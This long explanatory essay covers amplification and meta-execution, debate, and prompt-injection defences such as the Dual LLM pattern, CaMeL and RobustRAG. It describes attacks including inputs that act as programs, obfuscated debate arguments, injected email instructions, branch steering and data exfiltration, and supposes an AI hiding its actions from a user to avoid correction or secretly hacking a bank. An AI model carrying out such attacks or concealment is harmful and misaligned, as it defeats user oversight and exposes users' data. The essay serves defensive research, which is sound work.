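### An intuition that can't be taken apart

Some judgements have no steps to outline. A person may know the answer to a question that takes perhaps 20 seconds to ask, but be unable to say where the answer came from. Christiano supposed that most of these intuitions are right but a few are extremely unreliable. For instance, someone considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could build a case in which the most important step depends on that reaction.

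Christiano suggested that, besides asking about many variants of the question, the group could look at the question abstractly for reasons to distrust intuition about it, and compare the agent's responses to a range of similar questions. The group could also treat the agent's reaction as one piece of evidence. Copies that haven't considered the thought experiment would learn only that some thought experiment leads the agent to conclude that doing X is extraordinarily important. Christiano considered this compelling but not overwhelming evidence for X.

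How compelling a panicked reaction is depends on who chose the thought experiment. Suppose that, for an unimportant X, the agent panics at one thought experiment in 10,000. A panic over a randomly chosen thought experiment is then strong evidence that something is unusual about X. But an attacker who tries 100,000 thought experiments is practically certain to find one that causes a panic, even if X is unimportant. That panic is almost no evidence about X, and the group should give it hardly any weight. The copies therefore have to remember that an adversary may have selected what they are looking at.

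Christiano wasn't sure anyone would have grounds to call an appeal to intuition a vulnerability if it passed all of these tests. He had a similar doubt about the fixed point. In both cases, people's best available standard is the judgement they are trying to check. But an input that makes the agent do something it would bitterly regret is an attack, even if nobody can say in advance what is wrong with it.

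### The smallest questions are the same for every copy

The independence objection applies again once the questions can't be split any further. If one copy reliably gives a harmful answer to such a question, every other copy does too, so a vote among a thousand copies doesn't help. An attacker only has to send an input that leads the group to ask that question at an important point.

Saunders illustrated the problem with a lookup table. If an overseer can read only a finite list of inputs, the developers could record what it does with each one and replace it with the table. A comment under Dai's post adds that they could run a person on each input several times to capture any randomness. Each entry would then be an estimate of p(x) for one small question. All the copies share this table, so a single bad entry affects every copy.

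Large groups are also likely to come across rare bad entries without an attacker. Christiano gave a billion operations as an example of a starting budget for limiting a group's computation. If a task involved a billion small questions drawn at random, and one question in a billion was unsafe, the group would meet at least one unsafe question about 63 percent of the time. A hundred million tests would probably not have revealed the problem, as the earlier calculation shows.

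The finite list limits the damage a misled copy can do, because its replies have to be on the list too. If the rest of the list is safe, the copy can't send a message that persuades the others to act against the user. It can still give a wrong answer, which the others will use.

The list also gives the defender something definite to check. Nobody can examine every argument a superhuman intelligence might make, but at Christiano's pace one person could check a hundred million short questions in about 500 years, and 500 people could do it in one year. Saunders argued in the discussion with Dai that developers could prepare the overseer for these questions by having a whole community of researchers think for a long time about how to handle them. This differs from the repair Christiano originally wanted because it depends on people finding the bad entries. It is possible only if k₀ is low enough,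 and lowering k₀ leaves the copies with less of their knowledge.

Dai asked why a human overseer was needed if the overseer's work could be reduced to a table or a set of mechanical rules. Christiano replied that a person has much more expressive power than hand-written code, even when reading small inputs. He thought it mattered more that amplification could turn a correct but impractically slow procedure into a fast one, whether or not a person had supplied the procedure.

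He gave about even odds that, if amplification works well, it would rest on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans. Developers could check an answer from an explicit core by working out why it is right, but for a messy core they would have to rely mostly on tests, and every copy would share any errors the tests missed.

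## Attacks that survive decomposition

An attacker may be able to arrange harmless pieces so that they add up to something harmful, so the group can go wrong even if no copy ever reads anything that misleads it. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and the two largest awards in *Prize for probable problems* went to criticisms of working in small pieces. Wei Dai received $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility that way, and the commenter eric_langlois received $3,000 for an argument about security amplification. Saunders received the other $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that made the scheme look less promising.

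### An input that acts as a program

Langlois agreed that meta-execution makes each copy harder to corrupt, but thought the system would still be "quite vulnerable to adversarial inputs". Langlois's argument relies on meta-execution being able to imitate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can run any program. In meta-execution, one pointer can hold the contents of the tape and another the position of the reading head. The copies can therefore be organised to take a description of any program as input, run the program and return the result.

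A group of copies that can follow ordinary written instructions is already close to being organised like that, though no developer would do it on purpose. A recipe has the cook keep ingredients in bowls, repeat a step until the dough is smooth, and do something different if the dough is too wet. A programming language needs only the same storage, repetition and branching. If each copy can handle a step like "if [a] is too wet, add [b]", the group can also follow instructions that search for the message most likely to make the user give up a password, even if no copy knows what the instructions are for.

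Langlois suspected that any group useful enough to answer general questions would have this ability, because computer systems often acquire it by accident. For example, the processor instruction mov only copies data from one place to another, yet it is enough to build any program.

The closest comparison is return-oriented programming. Attackers used to break into programs by inserting code, until computers stopped running code that arrived as data. Return-oriented programming gets around this by reusing short fragments of code already in the program, each of which ends by reading from memory the address of the code to run next. An attacker who can overwrite those addresses decides the order in which the fragments run, and a large program usually has enough fragments to build whatever the attacker wants. The program's own developers wrote every fragment. Similarly, every copy might do exactly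 what its developers intended while the input determines which question comes next.

The comparison is limited because a copy, unlike a fragment of machine code, can ask what a step is for and refuse to continue. Running a stranger's program is also harmless in itself, since the group can report what the program would print without acting on it. It becomes dangerous when the group treats the output as its own decision about what to do. But a useful assistant often has to act on written instructions, and the complexity argument doesn't protect against this danger because it establishes only that each piece is safe.

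In his prize citation, Christiano called the argument "an intuition pump" for why security amplification might be harder than it looks. That seems fair, because Christiano wanted to make attacks harder to find, and Langlois gave no example of such an input and no estimate of how hard one would be to find. Christiano also told a participant in the thread that one of their earlier comments had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

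Another participant imagined the same kind of steering spread over many rounds of training. The attacker gives the earliest agents inputs that make them better at their task but leave them with a slightly distorted picture of the world. Nothing goes wrong until a much later, more capable agent acts on the distortion, and in the participant's example the personal assistants eventually start a communist revolution.

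### Copies that see too little to be suspicious

Saunders added to Langlois's argument. If developers can't prevent the group from running arbitrary programs, they have to hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. It would help if the group could recognise and refuse such inputs, but copies that each see very little would struggle to do so. Limiting what each copy sees may therefore make the group less secure, even though it makes each copy more secure.

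Suppose one letter in eleven is a scam. Suppose also that each of five features, such as a sudden deadline or a request for secrecy, is twice as common in scams as in honest letters. If the features occur independently, someone who reads the whole letter and finds all five should think it 76 percent likely to be a scam. A copy that sees only one of them should think it 17 percent likely. If copies raise an alarm only when they think a scam is more likely than not, no copy will raise one.

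The group can recover some of what it loses by having each copy report how suspicious its feature is and another copy combine the reports without reading the letter. This works for warning signs that somebody thought to ask about. It works less well if page nine of a contract contradicts page one, or if the letter leaves out something an honest letter would include, because no single piece contains the warning sign.

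### When every copy means well

Langlois worried about programs that arrive in the input. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the group might run a dangerous program even without an attacker, because it needed one to do difficult work. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other people, none of whom understood the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

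The name refers to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules that produce sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese, because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese anyway, and that this should worry anyone who hopes to build a good system out of good parts. If the whole understands something that none of its parts understand, the parts can't apply their good intentions to it, just as the person in the room is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders".

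Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic, is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, and then stops. Yudkowsky could see only one way for any number of such copies to invent the method, which was to operate, step by step, an intelligent program that none of them understood. Even if they were free to depart from the rules occasionally, they couldn't use that freedom well, because they couldn't tell whether the group was using the method for good or ill.

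Christiano accepted that good members don't guarantee a good group, but replied that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it comes from particular kinds of optimisation within the system. He planned to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability but no dangerous optimisation, and repeat. If that is possible, nobody has to understand the whole system, as long as no part of it is searching for outcomes the user wouldn't want. He thought a group could manage tasks that seemed to him even harder than Yudkowsky's example, but he couldn't test the example itself because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

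This answer works only if the group recognises dangerous optimisation, which can enter its reasoning very easily. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?", obtains a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but suppose the description is slightly wrong. The user would correct the group if they found out what it was doing, and that correction would be a bad outcome according to the mistaken description. The best plan according to the description may therefore include hiding the group's actions from the user.

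In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano said that asking what is best according to a description of someone's values would never be reliably safe, even with a very good description and only mild optimisation. He wanted the copies to ask what they should do given that the description is only their best guess, which gives them a reason to check with the user. They should also reject any plan that would take away the user's ability to stop them. Even for a task as simple as making toast, a copy that asks for the fastest method should ask about its disadvantages at the same time.

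Christiano acknowledged that being sensible isn't enough to avoid these mistakes. A person also has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he didn't yet know exactly what to tell people about this. He was counting on theoretical progress to provide the answer. The independence objection applies to the instructions too. If the developers teach the copies a dangerous way of asking a question, all of them will ask it that way.

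### What small pieces leave out

People who translate French well can't explain most of how they do it. They can use the skill only by reading a whole sentence, so a group whose members each see only part of the sentence loses much of the skill. Christiano, who credited this example to Dai, accepted the loss. He expected translation quality to fall with each round, until the agent might know no French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called what remained an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

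Christiano argued that the impoverished overseer might still be an adequate starting point. If large groups of such overseers can reason well, they can learn what they lack from dictionaries, books and human experts. Distillation can then store the results in a form as rich as a translator's intuition. Consulting outside sources brings its own risks, which Christiano hoped to deal with separately from training the agent.

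Dai argued that the same loss affects the abilities that make an agent safe. Being helpful also takes judgement that people can't spell out. A helper has to guess what someone means and would object to, and weigh the request against that person's wider interests and need to stay in control. An overseer that works only in small pieces would lose much of this judgement along with its knowledge of French. It would take requests too literally without noticing, because seeing that a sentence is ambiguous takes a good command of the language.

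Dai didn't think outside teachers would solve the problem either. An agent that learns from people in large pieces may corrupt their judgement with its questions and then learn from that corrupted judgement, while one that learns in small pieces misses the knowledge it needs. Dai also doubted that the early rounds were worth having. If those agents can do only literal-minded work, the developers might as well use ordinary machine learning to find out what helpfulness involves.

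Christiano replied by separating bad intentions from mistakes. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano counted that as a failure of competence, which he thought developers could probably prevent and the user could survive. He would have been more worried if the agent had hidden the hack because it knew the user would object. An agent that never works against correction can make many mistakes and still reach a good outcome. He therefore hoped to find a core of reasoning that avoids dangerous optimisation from the start and becomes better at understanding users through amplification. He wasn't optimistic about finding one that was already good at understanding them.

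Dai and Christiano disagreed partly over the meaning of "corrigible". Dai had taken it to include understanding the user about as well as a person would, while Christiano meant helping to the best of one's abilities, whatever those are. Christiano blamed the misunderstanding on his own unclear writing. Even with that settled, he called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

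The distinction between intentions and mistakes is less reassuring when there is an attacker. Christiano's definition of security describes bad behaviour as something like failing "to do even roughly what we want", and an honest misunderstanding can cause that failure. If the agent can't recognise a certain kind of ambiguity, an attacker can supply a sentence containing it whenever it would do the most damage. Every copy has the same gap in its knowledge, so every copy misreads the sentence the same way.

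A commenter under Dai's post described a trade-off in how much overseers are allowed to see. Overseers who see a lot may be generally competent but may stop trying to help after reading the wrong thing. If they see only a short list of inputs, they may keep trying to help but do it badly. The commenter didn't know whether any point in between would make overseers both competent enough and likely enough to keep trying to help.

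Participants in the discussion also considered mistakes that everyone shares. Christiano's method for interpreting sentences relies on the overseer's knowledge of language. One participant asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about something, so that every overseer believed the same falsehood. Another conceded that random variation wouldn't fix that, and suggested starting from a correct translation and tracing the error back through the subquestions. The first participant doubted that this would work on an exponentially large tree of subquestions. When a neural network makes a mistake, its training procedure can calculate how to adjust every part, but a group of copies has no obvious equivalent.

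In the prize thread, a participant complained that the scheme could apparently be safe with small pieces or match the best AI systems with large ones, but not both. Christiano replied that human expertise was a useful but potentially dangerous source of data, and that developers would have to deal with each such source in its own way. He was only trying to find a safe counterpart to a particular set of AI techniques. His position is consistent, but it leaves the translation example unsolved for anyone who wants a system that translates well and resists attack.

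### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Christiano later noted that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, which left the general idea without a procedure for carrying it out. Interest faded. Someone who later searched LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate had taken place, found one passing reference to meta-execution or security amplification in three years. Some experiments did test the related question of whether people can solve problems in small pieces, under the name factored cognition.

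The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can tell true conclusions from false ones. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The group rejected the claim if any step looked weak.

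This is one of the few tests of decomposition in which people deliberately built cases for false claims, but nobody refined those cases against the judges. The main analysis covered 49 claims, 25 of them false.

Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the group classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the settings for this result after seeing the data. A more natural rule accepted a step if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false. Under that rule, accuracy was 59 percent, which could easily be luck with so few claims. The experiment also couldn't show that two levels of argument were better than one.

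In the best setting, a step failed if any judge's estimate was below about 23 percent. Averaging the estimates would have let more false claims through, because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, even when the claim was false. Letting a single doubter reject a step can sometimes overcome this shared bias. Ought's judges were different people who disagreed a great deal, so there was often a doubter, but there may not be one among identical copies.

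Nine false claims got through under the more natural rule, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. This is close to the weakness Saunders described. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, but the hints were scattered and the opposing expert could reply only with short quotations. For many of the false claims, a single quotation made the claim look more than 60 percent likely, while the full review would have brought it below 10 percent.

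Sometimes the subclaims were true but didn't support the main claim. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this flaw, and the opposing expert had no quotation to show it to them. Ought suggested letting opponents explain their objections in their own words and dividing the argument into smaller steps, but hadn't tested either change.

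Few of the hints in a film review can be handed to someone who doesn't understand the rest of it, but some tasks divide much more easily. In the experiment described in *Solving math problems by relay*, people took turns working on a problem. One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

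Errors also accumulate over long tasks. EleutherAI had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solve nested arithmetic problems one step at a time. With one level of nesting, it got 66 percent right, up from 15 percent when it answered directly. With three levels, it got only 17 percent right, because a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Voting on each step can correct these errors, as it did for MAKER, but only on steps the model usually gets right.

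### A flaw that nobody can find

Longer arguments have a weakness that would hardly show in Ought's small ones. Beth Barnes described it in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), based on work with Christiano. In a debate between two AI systems, a dishonest debater can build an argument whose false step neither side can find. The honest debater then can't win the way it is supposed to, by pointing to that step so that the human judge has to check only that one.

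Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but factoring it is far beyond any known method on today's computers. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor between 2 and its square root. The debater divides this range into ten parts, claims that none contains a factor, and offers to divide any part again. One of the ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but can't tell which one without making progress towards finding the factor. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and the honest debater would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach a single number that the judge can check.

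The judge can't just accept that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument.

An attack can survive decomposition even if every copy judges its own step as well as anyone could. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and everyone knows that one is false but nobody can tell which. Each copy reasonably considers its step 99 percent likely to be true. A rule like Ought's, which rejects an argument if it has a weak step, would accept this one because no step looks weak. Assigning more copies to each step would not change the 99 percent estimate.

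*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around the problem. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example with the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it has no good way to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

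They proved that an honest debater in this kind of debate needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that depends on 10,000 subclaims all being true isn't stable. If the subclaims are independent and each is 99.99 percent likely, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can tolerate a little doubt about each of its parts, and some true claims may have no such argument.

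### Errors that come back with the question

Debate also relies on the human judge to answer the smallest questions correctly. If the judge is reliably wrong about one of them, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards it. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) is about this case. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because the judge makes the same systematic error each time, as copies of one agent do.

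Irving looks for a form of debate that would reach the right answer even if the judge were wrong on a small share of questions and nobody knew which ones.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 1 percent of questions, and there are many ways to argue for the right answer, each relying on ten of the judge's answers. If the errors are scattered, about 10 percent of these arguments contain an error, and a debater who chooses the argument can pick one that does. An argument chosen at random is free of errors about 90 percent of the time, so a vote over several random arguments will nearly always be right. The method of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld works for the same reason.

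The calculation assumes that different arguments run into different errors, but people's errors often come from a single mistaken rule, such as the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. If all the available arguments use that rule, choosing among them at random doesn't help. The 1 percent also has to hold for the questions that debates lead to, and the debaters influence which questions those are.

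## Systems that keep untrusted text away from the deciding model

An assistant that can read email and send money will eventually read an email from an attacker. Language models can't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read, so the assistant may obey instructions hidden in the email. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Several defences restrict what each run of a model can see and do, so that the model deciding how to act never reads the attacker's text.

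These systems resemble in structure meta-execution, in which copies work with pointers to text they haven't read. Most of them build on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed as a defence against prompt injection in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which doesn't mention Christiano's scheme.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison's assistant has two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, for example to send an email. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores the results, and gives the privileged model only the names under which it stored them.

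Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an order to delete the user's files, the order may completely compromise the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything, and the privileged model never reads the order.

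Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort the email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of those categories and pass it on, because a category name chosen in advance cannot contain new instructions.

Meta-execution limits how much of an attack any copy reads. Willison's pattern lets one model read the whole attack but gives it no power to act, on the assumption that it may "go rogue at any moment". A second model, the planner, never reads the untrusted text. The two can be copies of the same model, because an email that would mislead both is read only by the one that can't act. The protection therefore doesn't require the copies to have different weaknesses.

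### CaMeL, step by step

Willison's pattern protects the choice of actions better than their content. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes may be able to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there.

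Researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
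2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It gives the quarantined model the email and requires a reply in a set form, in this case an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The address comes from the email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
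4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy might allow email only to known addresses, and have the system ask the user about any other.

The privileged model finishes the program before any model reads the email, so the email can't add steps to it. This removes much of the danger Langlois described, in which an input acts as a program and determines what the group does next.

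### What CaMeL costs

The main test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within the threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

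Later tests found similar security but a much larger drop in completed tasks. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched on and the same model in both roles. For one of the three models tested, the average attack success rate fell from 28.3 to 0.4 percent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 87.0 to 40.4 percent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29.9 percent of tasks when there was no attack.

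These tests used different models and set-ups, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policies halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Developers also have to document the form of every tool's output in advance, because the program must handle the output before the privileged model has seen an example. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes this as a modest, one-time job.

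Writing the whole program in advance is a more serious limitation. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it discovers. They wrote 60 tasks that all require the agent to do this and to follow harmless instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53 percent of these tasks without an attack, and 38 percent of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model they tried, and none of the attacks succeeded.

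That last figure is weak evidence of security, because an agent that never finishes a task is easy to secure. Li and colleagues attribute the unfinished tasks to CaMeL's fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools.

### What the split can guarantee

The quarantined model can still give a wrong answer, and the program will use it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines the consequences with computer-checked proofs. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safety checks, but a model that never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. For example, suppose an assistant's job is to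 send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Getting the calendar by a trick doesn't count as a leak, because an ordinary request would have worked too.

The plain two-model pattern can fail this test. In Dongol's example, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes and an attacker's email, and writes a reply that the program sends to the attacker. If the email misleads the model, the reply may include the notes. With tags, the interpreter marks the reply as private because it depends partly on the notes, and blocks it.

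Dongol's proof for the tagged version covers every possible behaviour of the quarantined model, so the guarantee would hold even if p(x) were one for every input, whereas a vote among copies protects only if p(x) is below one half. However, the interpreter also refuses honest replies. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every action also passes the test, so developers have to check separately that the agent is still useful.

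Tags on data can also miss information that a program reveals through its choices. If it sends one of two harmless messages depending on a private fact, the choice of message reveals the fact. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to cover such cases, but Garby and colleagues found that its tracking can miss information leaked through steps that a program skips, or through retries that each reveal a little.

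Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that secret or untrusted data can't influence protected outputs unless the program contains an explicit exception, which a reviewer can look for. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker might infer from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL run without its policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

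Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, looks for any path through the program that would break a rule, such as one against cutting a computer off from the network without approval from the team that handles security incidents. It sends any violations back to the privileged model for repair. This catches bad plans early, but the values the quarantined model will return aren't known in advance, so CaMeL still has to apply its policies while the program runs.

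Most tests of such systems used attacks written before the defence existed, as did tests of many defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This result is encouraging, but the test used a single handwritten adaptive attack on an agent with a small model.

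### When the program has to look at the screen

An agent that operates a computer by clicking normally looks at the screen before every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the screen away from the privileged model, which plans by writing a program with a branch for each situation it can anticipate. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose a branch. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

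The test used 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 31 of them with a single program, and 62 when one success in five attempts was enough. So the approach works, but it fails on most of these tasks when only one attempt is allowed.

An attacker can't add actions to the program, but can try to send it down the wrong branch by making the quarantined model misread the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the model's reading with the web page's underlying code and having an independent model check the reading, but neither defence reliably stopped the attacks they designed. The independence objection therefore still matters for the model's readings of the screen. Each extra branch makes the agent more useful, but may also give the attacker another outcome to aim for.

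### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose assistant can be reliably secure with current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and making it impossible for untrusted text an agent has read to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to do this.

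| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the attack is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | The content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate run reads each document and gives a limited answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
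| Two models | The model with tools handles outside text only by name | The text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | The values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The steps taken before the removal |

Dongol proved a version of their principle. If the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so before or when it first reads outside text, the injection can't leak anything that the reference agent wouldn't. The proof assumes that each injection tries to make a single call and that the user's secrets don't affect whether the model obeys it. Under this rule, an agent can't read an email and then send a reply, because it would have lost the tool for sending.

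Of these designs, the map-reduce pattern most resembles a group of copies. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accountants. A separate run of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but the attacker could have got a file included anyway by supplying a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect the answers about other files, because the runs that judge them never read it.

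### Giving each copy a different passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already combined this kind of separation with voting. Its system, RobustRAG, is for models that answer questions using passages from a search engine. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one malicious passage can control the answer. In RobustRAG, separate runs of the model read separate passages, and the system combines their answers.

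Suppose each run reads one passage, and the most common answer wins. An attacker who controls m passages can change at most m votes. Each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two, which happens when it moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the leading answer still wins if its original lead is greater than 2m.

If ten passages produce a vote of 8 to 2, corrupting two of them can narrow it to 6 to 4 at most, so the answer stands. Corrupting three can produce a 5 to 5 tie, so the answer is no longer guaranteed.

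Xiang and colleagues state the condition in terms of the uncorrupted passages, among which the winner must lead by more than m, the number of corrupted passages. In the example, if two of the eight supporters are corrupted, the other passages vote 6 to 2, and the lead of four meets the condition. If three are corrupted, the others vote 5 to 2, and the lead of three falls short because it must be more than three.

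An attacker who can only add passages has less power, because the new passages push out those at the bottom of the search results. If both dissenting passages are in the bottom three, adding three malicious passages pushes them out. The seven original passages that remain all vote for the original answer, so it survives.

RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if all the copies are identical and the attacker knows everything about the system and can write passages that mislead a copy every time. The copies reading other passages never see the attack, so with random sampling switched off, they give the same answers they would have given without it. The earlier proof about voting assumed that all the copies read the same input. In RobustRAG they don't, so it answers the independence objection for attacks that reach only a few copies.

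Counting votes is harder when the answers are free text, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, drops the rare ones, and has the model answer the question from the rest. If one passage leads the model to answer "Mount Fuji", "Fuji" gets a count of one, and a threshold of two removes it.

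The attacker may still be able to push a few borderline words over the threshold. To guarantee an answer, the researchers run the model on every combination of keywords the attacker could produce. Fifteen borderline words give 32,768 combinations, and the researchers offer no guarantee for more than fifteen. This resembles a small version of Saunders's finite list of inputs, because the final run can receive only inputs the researchers have tested.

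The evaluation of RobustRAG focused mainly on cases where one passage in ten was malicious. On questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer for 38 percent of the questions, while the ordinary system could guarantee none. Across the experiments, the tested attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against ordinary systems and about 10 percent against RobustRAG.

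The guarantee requires a limit on the attacker's share of the input. Xiang and colleagues argue that a search engine provides one, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That seems reasonable for popular questions, but much less so for obscure ones that few honest pages discuss. If only three of ten passages contain the answer and the other copies reply "I don't know", the lead is three, and the guarantee covers only one corrupted passage. When the attacker writes the whole input, as with a single letter or argument, there is no honest majority.

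The task must also be one that copies can answer when each reads only part of the text. Naming the highest mountain qualifies, but checking a long contract for contradictions doesn't. Larger groups of passages give each copy more text but leave fewer votes. If ten passages are grouped into five pairs, one malicious passage spoils a fifth of the votes instead of a tenth.

### Wrong content passed on faithfully

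A quarantined model can summarize an email accurately and still pass on something false, such as the wrong time for a meeting. CaMeL's tags record that the time came from an email, but not whether it is right. Voting can fail in the same way. If eight of ten websites repeat one newspaper's mistake, the majority answer is wrong.

The user also reads text that the planner never sees. Willison describes an attack in which a summary tells the user to copy a block of coded text containing their private data into a website, and promises a funny picture in return. Asking the user to approve risky actions helps only if they read the requests, and people who see many requests soon click "OK" without thinking. These systems also trust the user's request, so an attacker who persuades the user to paste in text can reach the planner directly.

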